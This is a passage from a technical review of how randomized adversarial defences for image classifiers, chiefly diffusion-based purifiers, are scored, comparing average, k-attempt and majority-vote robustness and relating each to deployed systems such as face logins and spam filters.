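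The same method works for a vote over K draws. The evaluator records the labels from n draws, with n at least K, and calculates the share of all groups of K among them in which the correct label wins. With two labels, 12 correct draws out of 20 give an estimate of 0.70 for a five-draw vote. With more labels, the evaluator needs the count for every label, because the result depends on how the errors are divided among the wrong labels.

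Fixed-draw accuracy takes much more computing time to estimate, because each draw needs its own attack. Attacking more images with one draw each is therefore usually better than attacking the same image under many draws. Each image should have a different draw, since using one seed for all images would measure only the classifier that seed produces.

### Ten attempts need at least ten draws

Wang and colleagues derive the unbiased estimate in an equivalent form, C(n − k, f)/C(n, f), where f is the number of wrong labels. They also show, in their Theorem 2, that an unbiased estimate with the smallest possible variance exists only if n is at least k. With fewer than k draws, no unbiased estimate exists at all. The expected value of any estimate based on n draws is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, which cannot equal p<sup>k</sup> for every p if k is larger than n.

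The theorem also shows that the plug-in estimate overstates robustness when n is at most k. By Jensen's inequality, the same is true for larger n, though the error shrinks as n grows. In a test with k = 5, Wang and colleagues found the plug-in estimate "stable and accurate" once n reached k, but for some images it is still inaccurate at that point. With p = 0.9 and five draws, the plug-in estimate averages 0.70, whereas the true five-attempt accuracy is 0.59.

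They illustrate the theorem with two numbers for DiffPure that appear to be mislabelled. They write that a single draw overestimates ten-attempt robustness by 17.9 points, but they give 41.7% as the estimate and 59.6% as the true robustness, which would be an underestimate. The numbers make sense if they are attack success rates, because the robustness estimated from a single draw is then 58.3% and the ten-attempt value is 40.4%. Graphs of the same kind of estimate in their appendix show the attacker's chance of success, which supports this reading. But 40.4% doesn't match the 22.7% in their main results for DiffPure under their strongest attack, so the example may come from a weaker attack.

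Ten draws give little information about 1,000 attempts. An image with p = 0.75 passes all ten draws about 6% of the time but has practically no chance of passing 1,000. Without further assumptions, an evaluator with ten draws per image can only report the ten-attempt score as an upper limit on the 1,000-attempt score. To give a lower estimate, the evaluator needs a model of how many images have p very close to 1, such as the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed.

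### Scoring an attack on its own draws

An attack that tests ten draws at each of 100 steps and stops at the first wrong label gives the classifier up to 1,000 chances to make a mistake. The table shows the effect for an attack that never lowers p.

| p throughout the attack | Survives 10 fresh draws | Survives 1,000 draws during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 90.5% |
| 0.999 | 99.0% | 36.8% |
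| 0.99 | 90.4% | under 0.01% |

This is a selection error, because the evaluator looks through many random results and picks one that favours the attacker. The count would be correct for an attacker who sends every intermediate image to the real system. But a white-box attacker usually runs the attack on a private copy of the classifier, where a wrong label gains the attacker nothing, and sends only the finished image to the real system.

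Kassis and colleagues calculate Wor.Rob this way, with ten purifications at each step of an attack that runs for up to 100 steps, "terminating upon success". An image may therefore have to be classified correctly on all 1,000 draws, so the result can be well below a score based on ten attempts.

The algorithm of Wang and colleagues has a similar fault, because it returns the lowest result over all steps. Their attacks run for up to 150 steps with ten draws per step. If p stayed at 0.9 throughout, the lowest of 150 ten-draw averages would be about 0.59. The fault would matter much less if they averaged over all 512 test images before taking the minimum, since that average varies far less from step to step, but they write the algorithm for a single image.

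The remedy, as with single-draw evaluation, is to freeze the finished image and score it on fresh draws. An evaluator who chooses among several finished images also needs one set of draws to choose the image and another to score it.

Deterministic classifiers do not need this precaution. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks using AttackBench, which keeps the best alteration found within a fixed number of queries, even if later steps found worse ones. With a random classifier, an alteration may look best only because the classifier had an unlucky draw.

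Freezing the image does not correct for an attack that stopped too early. If a chance error ends the attack at its third step, p may still be 0.9, and fresh draws will make the classifier look robust. The attack should continue until it has used all its steps or the classifier mislabels the image on most draws.

### How AutoAttack treats chance errors

AutoAttack, the standard suite that Croce and Hein introduced, combines four attacks. For a deterministic classifier, it counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. For random classifiers, Croce and Hein instead average 20 gradients at each step and, for each image, take the attack that does best on average over five runs. They leave out FAB, one of the four attacks, because the images it produces lie so close to the point where the label changes that a little randomness can undo the attack.

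Averaging five runs still leaves some selection error if the same runs are used both to choose the attack and to compute the score, as appears to be the case. If two attacks each lower p to 0.6, the lower of two five-draw averages is 0.48 on average. For one of the tested defences, the two strongest attacks left accuracies of 48.8% and 49.4%, while the combined attack left 45.6%. Some of this difference may be real, because different attacks can succeed on different images.

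Liu and colleagues found that the released code's version for random classifiers accepts an attacked image after only one wrong label, which can make the result too high or too low. Suppose an image is always classified correctly before any attack, attack A lowers p to 0.6, and attack B can lower it to 0.2. The code runs A, tests once, and runs B only if the label was correct.

- By the code's own count, the image survives with probability 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%.
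- In 40% of runs, a chance error after A stops the search, and the code keeps the weaker image from A. If neither test gives an error, it keeps the original image.
- On fresh draws, the images the code has kept are classified correctly 46% of the time, although the image from B would be classified correctly only 20% of the time.

Liu and colleagues corrected the code by testing each candidate 20 times and keeping the one with the lowest accuracy. With the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10, measured accuracy fell from 62.1% to 56.3% for DiffPure, from 57.8% to 46.9% for a purifier based on DDPM, and from 50.2% to 40.6% for a purifier that adds noise only at the start. The corrected attack took nearly 25 hours on the DDPM purifier, five times as long as the averaged-gradient attack they used for their other tests.

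Buntender submitted the correction to AutoAttack's public code in *Fixed evaluation of models with random defenses*. Buntender warns of an "inflated success rate", whereas Liu and colleagues found that the code overestimated robustness. Both can be true, as the example shows, because the code's own count and a test on fresh draws err in opposite directions. The proposal is still listed as open, and its last comment dates from January 2025.

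Kassis and colleagues describe the corrected test as counting an image as broken if any of 20 purifications fails. With that rule they report 30.9% for DiffPure, about 25 points below the 56.3% from Liu and colleagues, and they attribute the gap to their more accurate gradients. But Liu and colleagues describe choosing the image with the lowest accuracy over 20 tests, which is not the same as requiring all 20 to be correct. If their 56.3% is an average, part of the gap comes from the stricter rule.

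RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, accepts only classifiers whose predictions are fully deterministic. Its stated reason is that random defences, except those with provable guarantees, often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. It therefore sets no common counting rule for random classifiers, and researchers still choose their own.

### Accuracy without an attack

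A random classifier also makes mistakes on unaltered images, and a strict rule counts more of them. Wang and colleagues measured this for three purifiers. GDMP is a version of diffusion purification that uses the input image as a guide while removing noise. LM adjusts the image until the diffusion model assigns it a higher likelihood. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNette contains ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet.

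| Purifier and images | Average over draws | All ten draws correct |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 93.26% | 83.79% |
| LM, CIFAR-10 | 87.77% | 74.61% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-100 | 53.18% | 26.52% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-100 | 64.20% | 40.23% |
| LM, CIFAR-100 | 68.09% | 46.29% |
| DiffPure, ImageNette | 97.03% | 95.31% |

On CIFAR-100, the ten-draw rule halves DiffPure's score even without an attack. An evaluator who compared a ten-draw score under attack with the average accuracy on unaltered images would attribute this drop to the attack too. Evaluators should therefore use the same rule to measure accuracy with and without an attack.

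Kassis and colleagues may have mixed the two rules. They list their ten-draw scores for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 beside an accuracy of 89.1% without an attack. That accuracy is close to the average that Wang and colleagues found and far above the score they found for ten correct draws. If the 89.1% comes from single draws, the difference between the two columns overstates the attack's effect, perhaps by more than ten points.

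### A reporting procedure

An evaluator can obtain the average, vote and k-attempt scores from one set of labels:

1. State whether the system answers from one draw or from a vote, how many draws a vote uses, and whether a repeated input gets fresh draws.
2. Finish the attack on every image, choose the best alteration, and freeze it.
3. Classify each frozen image on n fresh, independent draws and record every label. Use at least as many draws as the largest k in the report, and preferably several times as many.
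4. Calculate each score with its standard error, using C(c, k)/C(n, k) for k attempts.
5. Do the same for the unaltered images, including those that the classifier sometimes gets wrong.
6. Publish a histogram of c/n, the estimated p, for the attacked and the unaltered images, and state n.

The histogram shows how p varies across images, which an average does not, but random error from the draws also affects the heights of its bars. With ten draws, an image with p = 0.95 lands in the "ten out of ten" bar 60% of the time, so that bar can be higher than the share of images that would survive any number of attempts.

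## One family of defences scored by each rule

Published robust accuracies for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with the 8/255 limit, range from about 10% to over 80%. Later evaluations gave lower figures because they used stronger attacks and, in some cases, stricter scoring rules. Several groups have attacked the same purifiers in front of the same two classifiers, WideResNet-28-10 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of each change.

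### Stronger attacks under one rule

Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022 and reported 70.64% accuracy with the smaller network, scoring one purification of each attacked image. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured 46.84% with the same network, averaged over five runs. Both figures estimate expected accuracy, so the 24-point drop comes almost entirely from the change of attack.

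Most of the improvement came from better gradients. Nie and colleagues had used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the purification and accumulates numerical errors. Lee and Kim instead let the attacker purify in fewer, larger steps, so that an ordinary gradient calculation fits in memory. With PGD, this change alone lowered accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%. With the new gradients, accuracy under AutoAttack was still 63.60%, so an evaluator who used AutoAttack instead of PGD would have reported a score about 17 points higher under the same rule.

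In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) report a lower score of 45.83%. They compare it with scores for the larger network, 71.29% from Nie and colleagues and 51.13% from Lee and Kim, so it does not continue the series from 70.64% to 46.84%. Their attack takes 200 steps and averages 20 draws per gradient. Doubling either number changed the result by less than half a percentage point, which suggests that their attack had reached its limit, though another kind of attack could do better.

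GDMP, the purifier that uses the input image as a guide, lost even more. Earlier evaluators had attacked it with BPDA, which computes gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged. Lee and Kim measured 75.59% with BPDA and 24.06% with their own gradients.

### One attack under two rules

Wang and colleagues give the clearest comparison of the rules because they scored every attack both by the average over ten draws and by the share of images that were correct on all ten. They used 512 CIFAR-10 images and the larger network. Their own attack, DiffHammer, searches for draws that share a weakness and weights the gradients from those draws more heavily. DiffAttack adds further targets along the purification process.

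| Attack, limit 8/255 | DiffPure, average | DiffPure, all ten correct | GDMP, average | GDMP, all ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 70.74% | 36.72% | 80.57% | 51.95% |
| DiffAttack | 57.60% | 33.79% | 52.83% | 37.70% |
| PGD | 52.73% | 31.05% | 49.41% | 36.91% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% | 41.64% | 27.54% |

Under DiffHammer, DiffPure leads GDMP by 0.9 points on the average, but GDMP leads by five points when all ten draws must be correct. The 0.9-point lead is well within sampling error, so DiffHammer alone would be weak evidence that the ranking reverses with the rule. The ranking also reverses under PGD and DiffAttack, where DiffPure has larger leads on the average, of 3.3 and 4.8 points. Under BPDA, GDMP leads under both rules.

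The reversal happens because DiffPure gets more of its average from images that fail at least once, and the stricter rule gives no credit for those images. Under DiffHammer, switching to the stricter rule lowers DiffPure's score by 19.9 points, nearly half of its average, and GDMP's by 14.1 points, about a third. GDMP's results must therefore be more consistent from draw to draw. A plausible reason is that its guidance pulls every purified image back towards the same input.

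Attacks against DiffPure had a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 on 46.3% of images, which fits this account. If that share comes from the same run as the DiffHammer scores, the classifier labelled about 23% of the images correctly on all ten draws, 46% on some and 31% on none. It would then have labelled the images with mixed results correctly on about 43% of draws on average.

A third purifier, LM, comes last under both rules, with an average of 16.15% and 8.01% correct on all ten draws. The ranking also stays the same on two other datasets, where Wang and colleagues used a limit of 4/255:

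| DiffHammer, limit 4/255 | DiffPure | GDMP | LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, average | 27.83% | 37.64% | 41.11% |
| CIFAR-100, all ten correct | 4.69% | 12.50% | 18.75% |
| ImageNette, average | 38.36% | 33.98% | 26.25% |
| ImageNette, all ten correct | 31.25% | 28.91% | 21.88% |

The gap between the rules varies widely with the dataset and the perturbation limit. For DiffPure it is 23 points on CIFAR-100 but only 7 on ImageNette, so no fixed correction can convert an average into a ten-attempt score. On CIFAR-10 it is 14 points without an attack, 31 at a limit of 4/255 and 20 at 8/255. A weak attack moves many images from p near 1 to intermediate values, where the gap is largest, and a stronger attack moves more of them towards 0, where the gap is small again.

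### How much of a fall belongs to the attack?

Suppose one paper reports DiffPure's average under BPDA, 70.74%, and a later paper reports its ten-draw score under DiffHammer, 22.66%. The second score is 48 points lower, and we can divide that difference in two ways using the table above.

| Order of the changes | Due to the attack | Due to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Change the attack, then the rule | 28 points | 20 points |
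| Change the rule, then the attack | 14 points | 34 points |

Both divisions are correct. The better attack gains less under the strict rule because many images had already failed at least once under BPDA. When a paper changes both the attack and the rule, the number of points due to the attack therefore depends on which rule is held fixed, and the paper needs to specify it. The simplest remedy is to score both the old and the new attack under both rules, as Wang and colleagues did.

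### Any failure and majority vote

Kassis and colleagues scored purification in more ways, but they changed the attack or the classifier between several of the scores. All the tests below use 256 CIFAR-10 images, the 8/255 limit and what they call full gradients, which are computed through every purification step.

| Attack steps | Network | When an image survives | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
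| 10 | Smaller | One final draw is correct | 48.05% | 19.53% |
| 20 | Smaller | All 20 final draws are correct | 30.86% | 10.55% |
| 20 | Larger | All 20 final draws are correct | 35.16% | 8.59% |
| Up to 100 | Larger | All ten draws are correct at every step | 17.19% | 7.03% |
| Up to 100 | Larger | The vote of ten is correct | 39.45% | 16.80% |
| Up to 100 | Larger | The vote of 128 is correct | 47.72% | 32.81% |

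The single-draw score of 48.05% is close to the 46.84% that Lee and Kim found with the same network. The change of scoring rule explains most of the fall from 48.05% to 30.86%, but not all of it, because the second attack also took twice as many steps and averaged 10 draws per gradient instead of 128.

The any-failure score of 17.19% is about half the 35.16% that the same network achieved on 20 final draws. The attack behind the lower score was longer and also counted failures along the way. (Kassis and colleagues give the same pair of scores, 35.16% and 8.59%, for a test with one draw at each of up to 100 steps. Two exact matches between such different tests are suspicious, and one table may have reused figures from the other.)

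With ten draws, both purifiers score more than twice as high under the vote as under the any-failure rule. For DiffPure, 101 of the 256 images count as robust instead of 44, and for GDMP, 43 instead of 18. This compares two systems as well as two rules. The attacks also stop at different points, at the first wrong label for the any-failure rule and at the first wrong vote for the vote, so the final images may differ.

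DiffPure leads GDMP under both rules here, so the reversal does not recur. Kassis and colleagues explain this by arguing that earlier attacks left GDMP's guidance out of the gradient, even though the input affects the result through the guidance as well as through the purified picture. When they reran DiffHammer with their own gradients, GDMP's any-failure score fell from 27.54% to 7.81% and DiffPure's from 22.66% to 10.16%. The images and the details of the count differ between the two papers, but GDMP's earlier lead under the strict rule may have been partly due to a weaker attack. The reversal shows that the choice of rule can change a ranking, but it is poor evidence that GDMP resists repeated attempts better than DiffPure.

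The paper by Kassis and colleagues, where readers may look for the reversal, swaps two of the PGD scores it reprints from Wang and colleagues, giving DiffPure 36.91% and GDMP 31.05%. On ImageNet, with eight draws and a limit of 4/255, the two purifiers were nearly tied in front of the same classifier, at about 21% under the any-failure rule and 33% under the vote.

### The best attack also depends on the rule

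Kassis and colleagues compared DiffHammer with a standard attack, giving both the same gradients.

| Purifier and rule | Standard attack | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, any failure | 17.19% | 10.16% |
| DiffPure, vote of ten | 39.45% | 38.28% |
| GDMP, any failure | 7.03% | 7.81% |
| GDMP, vote of ten | 16.80% | 25.39% |

They attribute the any-failure differences to random variation, rely on the votes, and conclude that DiffHammer is no improvement. But on DiffPure, 44 images survived the standard attack and only 26 survived DiffHammer. Even if no image survived both, two equally strong attacks would split those 70 survivors at least this unevenly only about 4% of the time.

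A better explanation is that the two attacks suit different rules. DiffHammer concentrates on a group of vulnerable draws, which helps to produce one wrong label in ten draws but changes the majority vote only if the group contains more than half of them. Under the vote, GDMP withstood DiffHammer on 22 more images than it did the standard attack. An evaluator should therefore choose the strongest attack separately for each rule, and name the rule when claiming that one attack beats another.

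### What voting adds, and where it fails

A vote of 128 draws raised DiffPure's score from 39.45% to 47.72% and GDMP's from 16.80% to 32.81%, even though the attacker also averaged 128 draws per gradient instead of ten. Kassis and colleagues take this as evidence for voting, but part of the gain may come from how they count, because their attack holds a new vote at every step and stops at the first wrong one. If an image has p = 0.7 and all its errors give the same wrong label, a vote of ten is wrong about 5% of the time, so at least one of 100 votes will almost certainly be wrong. A vote of 128 would almost never get that image wrong. So the larger vote removes chance failures during the attack as well as making the final answer more reliable.

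When Lee and Kim combined the results of up to 40 purification runs, accuracy on unaltered images rose by as much as 8 points, but accuracy under attack stayed level. As in Däubener and Fischer's tests, gains on some attacked images may have cancelled losses on others.

A vote also helps less if its draws share some of their randomness. Wang and colleagues tested DiffSmooth, which purifies an image once, makes many noisy copies of the result and takes a vote over them. The vote evens out the noise in the copies but not the noise in the purification, which all the copies share. At an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, DiffSmooth scored 63.18% on average but only 42.58% when all ten answers had to be correct. At a limit of 1.0, the scores were 45.29% and 10.16%.

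A different kind of attack defeated even the vote of 128. Kassis and colleagues limited how different the altered picture should look from the original to a person, instead of how much each pixel could change. They tried four combinations of purifier and network on CIFAR-10. DiffPure with the larger network was the most robust and scored 3.13%, while the other three scored between 0% and 2.73%. These scores are not comparable with the 47.72% above, because the attacker could make changes that the 8/255 limit forbids. They show that voting gives little protection once an attacker can lower p below one half on nearly every image.

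Single draws can still often be correct when the vote score is very low. A vote's error can be up to twice the single-draw error, so expected accuracy on the same images could be as high as 52%.

### MimicDiffusion

MimicDiffusion is a purifier that generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67% with the smaller network. Kassis and colleagues argue that the original attack had no useful gradient to follow, because the only route from the input to the answer runs through the guidance, and standard software does not compute the second derivatives this route needs. With those derivatives restored and 128 draws, they measured the following:

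| Network | Published | Vote of 128 correct | All 128 draws correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 92.67% | 25.78% | 2.73% |
| Larger | 92.26% | 27.73% | 4.30% |

The fall from 92.67% to 2.73% reflects both a better attack and a much stricter rule. The vote score gives a minimum for the attack's share. The vote was wrong on 74.22% of images, so by the same factor of two, the single-draw error was at least 37% and the average score was at most about 63%. If the published figure is an average over draws, the better attack accounts for at least 30 of the 90 points. Its actual share is probably higher, since an average of 63% would require the best possible result on every image.

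MimicDiffusion was far ahead of DiffPure and GDMP on its published figure, but it scored below both under the vote of 128 with the larger network.

### Purifying before a robust classifier

The purifiers so far protected ordinarily trained classifiers. A purifier can also protect an adversarially trained classifier, which already resists some attacks. When Nie and colleagues tried this with DiffPure and attacked the combination using adjoint gradients, it appeared more robust than the classifier alone.

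Lee and Kim found the opposite with stronger gradients. One adversarially trained classifier scored 69.03% on its own and 58.24% behind DiffPure. Another, trained with TRADES, scored 55.32% on its own and 54.02% behind DiffPure. These are all averages, so the stronger attack was enough to turn the reported gain into a loss.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test under two rules, with one classifier trained by TRADES and another by a method called AWP. The table gives the lowest score across four attacks.

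| Classifier and rule | No purifier | DiffPure | GDMP | LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP, average | 60.0% | 51.8% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| AWP, all ten correct | 60.0% | 35.2% | 45.7% | 40.4% |
| TRADES, average | 53.1% | 49.3% | 51.6% | 53.1% |
| TRADES, all ten correct | 53.1% | 31.8% | 41.4% | 39.3% |

The classifiers without a purifier are deterministic, so their scores do not depend on the rule. Adding a purifier lowers the average score by 0 to 8 points, and most of the smaller drops are too close to the sampling error on 512 images to be meaningful. When all ten draws must be correct, the drop is 12 to 25 points. An operator who looked only at the averages might accept GDMP or LM as harmless additions, perhaps to protect against other kinds of attack, but both make the system clearly worse against an attacker with ten attempts.

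Most of the robustness in these combinations still comes from adversarial training. With LM in front, an ordinary classifier got only 8% of images right on all ten draws, while either adversarially trained classifier got about 40%.

### How a 2026 defence counts success

More recent work has not settled on one rule. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a purifier that uses much more noise than DiffPure. It adds noise before and during the cleaning, and steers the picture towards a randomly chosen point near the input. They claim a robust accuracy of 44.23% on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255, 2.07 points above the previous best.

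Nguyen and colleagues follow Lee and Kim's evaluation, with 20 draws per gradient, and copy the scores of earlier purifiers from the original papers. Their comparison therefore depends on the choices made in those papers, including the use of a mean over runs as the score. It also appears to mix systems and attacks. They imply a previous best of about 42.16%, which nearly matches the 42.15% that Lee and Kim reported for their own purifier. That purifier combines ten complete runs for each answer, whereas NADD uses one. Lee and Kim obtained their figure with PGD, while Nguyen and colleagues attribute theirs to AutoAttack, which was much weaker than PGD against DiffPure. If the claim rests on these two numbers, a lead of two points does not establish which purifier is more robust.

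The choice of rule matters especially for NADD, because its extra noise could increase the number of images it classifies correctly on some draws and incorrectly on others. Its average accuracy of 44.23% is only an upper limit on the share of images it would classify correctly on all ten draws. DiffPure had a similar average of 42.54% on CIFAR-10 under DiffHammer, but it classified only 22.66% of images correctly on all ten draws.

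## Which score suits which deployed system

NADD's average of 44.23% may be good enough for one system and useless for another, depending on what an attacker can do. An operator can choose the right score by answering five questions about the system:

- How many attempts does an attacker get?
- Does each attempt bring a fresh draw?
- Can the attacker see whether an attempt worked?
- What does a failed attempt cost the attacker?
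- Is one success enough, or does the attacker need many?

An attacker can gain from resubmitting an exact copy of an input only if the system makes a fresh random draw for each attempt. Whether another attempt is worthwhile then depends on the resources it requires.

### What another attempt is worth

Let c be the cost of one attempt and V the value of a success to the attacker. An attempt on an image with per-image accuracy p succeeds with probability 1 − p, so trying again pays as long as

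(1 − p)V > c.

The attacker needs 1/(1 − p) attempts on average to succeed once, so they should expect to spend c/(1 − p). This is less than V exactly when the inequality holds.

Suppose a success is worth 50 dollars and each attempt costs 2 dollars.

| Per-image accuracy p | Expected gain per attempt (dollars) | Expected spend to first success (dollars) | Worth trying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 200 | No |
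| 0.9 | 5 | 20 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 20 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 45 | 2.22 | Yes |

The attacker breaks even at p = 1 − c/V, or 0.96. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.97 therefore makes the attack unprofitable, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 only makes it more expensive.

If the draws are independent, a failed attempt does not change the probability p that the next one succeeds. An attacker who knows p and finds the first attempt worthwhile will therefore keep trying until one succeeds, unless the attacker runs out of money or the operator intervenes. A white-box attacker can estimate p beforehand on a private copy of the classifier.

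An attacker who does not know p lowers their estimate of it with each failure. If they start by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, after n failures they should estimate the chance that the next attempt succeeds as 1/(n + 2). In the example, the expected payoff of the next attempt, 50/(n + 2) dollars, falls to 2 dollars after 23 failures, and the attacker gives up.

Attackers who cannot see the result also stop sooner, because an earlier attempt may already have succeeded. If only the first success has value, attempt k is worth making when p<sup>k−1</sup>(1 − p)V > c. The attacker then makes nine attempts when p = 0.9, with a 61% chance that at least one works, and five when p = 0.6, with a 92% chance.

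If each failed attempt also costs the attacker a penalty F, an attempt is profitable only when (1 − p)V > c + pF. With F = 100 dollars, the attack in the example is profitable only if p is below 0.32.

Goodfellow describes a building where a guard photographs each visitor and a face recognition system checks the picture. An intruder may fool the system by wearing glasses with patterned frames, but risks arrest if the glasses fail. Goodfellow points out that the intruder could buy a copy of the system and look for glasses that fool it before going near the building.

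Randomness can help the defender here. If the system is deterministic, glasses that fool the copy will also fool the real system, provided the guard's photograph is similar enough. If it is random, an intruder can learn only p by testing the copy, and one with p = 0.3 still faces a 30% risk of arrest. Randomness is most useful when failed attempts have serious consequences for the attacker, whereas the Nag Factor assumes that the consequences are minor.

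### Lockouts and extra accounts

A lockout after k failed attempts fixes the k in k-attempt accuracy, at least for one account. The attacker then makes (1 − p<sup>k</sup>)/(1 − p) attempts on average, and the expected profit is

(1 − p<sup>k</sup>) (V − c/(1 − p)).

The second bracket is the profit without a lockout, so a lockout makes a profitable attack less profitable but never turns it into a loss. With p = 0.9 and a limit of five attempts, the attacker succeeds 41% of the time and expects to make $12.29 instead of $30.

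A lockout deters the attacker only if replacing the account costs enough to make the attack unprofitable. At 10 dollars per account, an attacker who keeps buying accounts spends 44 dollars on average before succeeding, less than the 50 dollars gained. At 15 dollars per account, the attacker spends 57 dollars on average, more than the gain.

An attacker with m accounts gets mk attempts. The image with p = 0.9 survives five attempts 59% of the time, but ten accounts give the attacker 50 attempts, and the image survives all of them only 0.5% of the time. The operator should therefore score the system at the total number of attempts an attacker can make across all accounts, not at the limit for one account.

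An impostor who wants to enter one particular person's account is helped by an attempt counter that resets, but not by extra accounts. If the system allows five attempts a day, the impostor has 150 in a month, and an image with p = 0.99 survives all of those only 22% of the time, compared with 95% for a single day. An impostor who would accept any account can also try five times on each of many accounts.

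A stricter limit on attempts locks out more legitimate users. If the system recognises a genuine user with probability 0.6 on each attempt, a limit of five locks that user out 1% of the time, and a limit of two does so 16% of the time.

### Matching the score to the system

| System | What the attacker needs | Fitting score |
|---|---|---|
| Face login with a lockout | One success within a limited number of attempts | k-attempt accuracy at the total number of attempts available |
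| Malware filter without a lockout | One success in as many attempts as they can afford | k-attempt accuracy for large k |
| Spam filter without a lockout | Many delivered copies | Expected accuracy, with the distribution of p |
| Camera that combines many frames | Wrong labels on enough frames of one sighting | Majority-vote accuracy on whole clips, if the camera votes |
| One-off submission | Success on the only attempt | Expected accuracy |

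An impostor at a face login sees immediately whether each attempt worked and needs only one success, so expected accuracy would understate the risk. A score that allows 1,000 attempts would overstate it if the lockout works and its count of failed attempts never resets.

A malware filter and a spam filter may run on the same mail server but need different scores. One malicious attachment that gets through may be enough to infect a company. If the malware filter stops each copy of an attachment with probability p, it stops all k copies with probability p<sup>k</sup>. The operator therefore needs to know how many attacks leave p extremely close to 1, and can learn little about that from a ten-attempt score.

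A spammer earns a little from each delivered message. If p is 0.9, about 1,000 of 10,000 copies get through. K-attempt accuracy is practically zero whether p is 0.9 or 0.99, although the filter lets through only a tenth as much spam at 0.99.

Expected accuracy predicts how much spam gets delivered only if the spammer cannot choose the best image. A spammer who can will send the last of the five attacked images, and about 9,000 of 10,000 copies will get through, instead of the 3,600 that expected accuracy predicts. The operator should therefore also check the lowest values of p.

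A deterministic filter is no safer here, because a spammer who finds one mistake can repeat it. Goodfellow calculates that such a classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 10,000 to keep its error rate at 5% over 10,000 inputs under this attack.

With the camera, each frame may be a fresh draw, but one wrong label is not enough for the attack to succeed. If the system acts on the most frequent label and all errors give the same wrong label, the frames work like the draws in a vote. The attacker has to push p below one half. Once it is, more frames make the attack more reliable.

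Other ways of combining frames need their own calculation. If a camera classifies each frame correctly with probability p = 0.6 and raises an alarm after five wrong frames in a row, any given five frames will trigger the alarm only 1% of the time. But over 100 frames, about three seconds of ordinary video, such a run occurs 46% of the time.

These figures assume that errors on different frames are independent. But neighbouring frames look alike, and a camera that keeps the same noise for a whole clip may make the same mistake on every frame. The evaluator should therefore run whole clips through the system and count a clip as broken if the final decision is wrong. If the attacker can walk past again, each pass is another attempt.

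In a one-off submission, for example, an applicant uploads a photograph once and the system permanently accepts or rejects it. With the five attacked images, about 36% of dishonest applicants should succeed. The ten-attempt score of 27% would make the system look much worse than it is. If the system decides by vote, expected accuracy is the average probability that the vote is correct.

### What researchers recommend

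Lucas and colleagues advise against randomness in testing as well as deployment. If a defence uses randomness, they want evaluators to test a deterministic version too. Besides resubmission, they are concerned that randomness interferes with label-only attacks, which evaluators use to find weaknesses that gradient attacks miss.

An experiment supports this advice. It tested a defence that adds noise to a picture and then adjusts the picture towards what an "energy-based" model rates as realistic. Fixing the noise made almost no difference to the defence's robustness at any of four perturbation limits.

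Their advice suits a malware filter whose attacker can retry with little effort. It suits the guarded building less well, and it assumes that the deterministic version stays robust against an attacker who knows its noise. DiffPure did not meet that condition, since fixing its starting noise lowered its score by 21 points in their own test. Testing a deterministic version as well is useful for every system, because it helps show how much of the robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the random draw.

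Wang and colleagues recommend testing with at least as many draws per image as the attacker has attempts. This is easy for a login that allows five attempts. For a filter without a limit, the evaluator has to choose a number, but even 1,000 is feasible. At the speed Kassis and colleagues measured for batches of 128, purifying 512 CIFAR-10 photographs 1,000 times each would take one A100 processor about 30 hours.

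Wang and colleagues also suggest that designers aim for a defence where no single alteration works on more than a few draws. That would push p towards 1, but an attacker could still get through by retrying.

Kassis and colleagues recommend deploying a majority vote because spam and phishing filters often cannot limit retries. In the example where each attempt costs 2 dollars, a vote of 101 draws raises the attacker's expected cost on an image with p = 0.6 from 5 to about 96 dollars, which is more than the 50 dollars the attack brings in. About 75 draws would be enough to make the attack unprofitable. On an image with p = 0.1, however, the vote lowers the expected cost from 2.22 to 2 dollars.

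Kassis and colleagues report that the vote score for purified CIFAR-10 images levels off at around 128 draws. They also argue that a system that counts attempts still cannot control which draw comes up. This is true, but a limit of k attempts keeps the attacker's chance of success at or below 1 − p<sup>k</sup>, so limiting attempts is worthwhile with or without a vote.

For a filter that allows unlimited retries, the advice to vote conflicts with the advice to remove randomness. Voting only delays an attacker who keeps resubmitting, whereas a classifier with fixed noise gives the same answer every time. The operator can fix the noise if the classifier still resists an attacker who knows it well enough. Otherwise, a large vote is safer, provided the attacker cannot predict the draws and p stays above one half on most images.

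### Can the operator limit the number of attempts?

An operator might object that nobody gets 1,000 attempts, because the system limits how fast users can submit inputs and refuses repeated inputs. If these measures work, k is small and even a ten-attempt score may be too pessimistic.

A rate limit by itself only delays the attacker. A limit of ten attempts an hour still allows 1,680 a week. For an image with p = 0.99, the classifier makes its first error after 100 attempts on average, or about ten hours.

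Refusing exact copies doesn't stop an attacker either, because they can change one or two colour values by a single step. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, this gives nearly 19 million different files, each in effect another attempt at the same image.

A detector that flags similar images does better. If every alteration stays within 8 steps of the original on each colour value, any two alterations are within 16 steps of each other. A detector that flags all pairs within 16 steps would catch every permitted alteration of a photograph except the first one submitted, as long as it compares inputs across all accounts.

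But real attackers do not have to respect the evaluator's limit. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel can change many colour values by far more than 16 steps, yet a person would barely notice. The attacker can also take a new photograph and prepare a new alteration. The classifier's chance of surviving is then the product of the values of p for the different pictures, which may be no higher than before.

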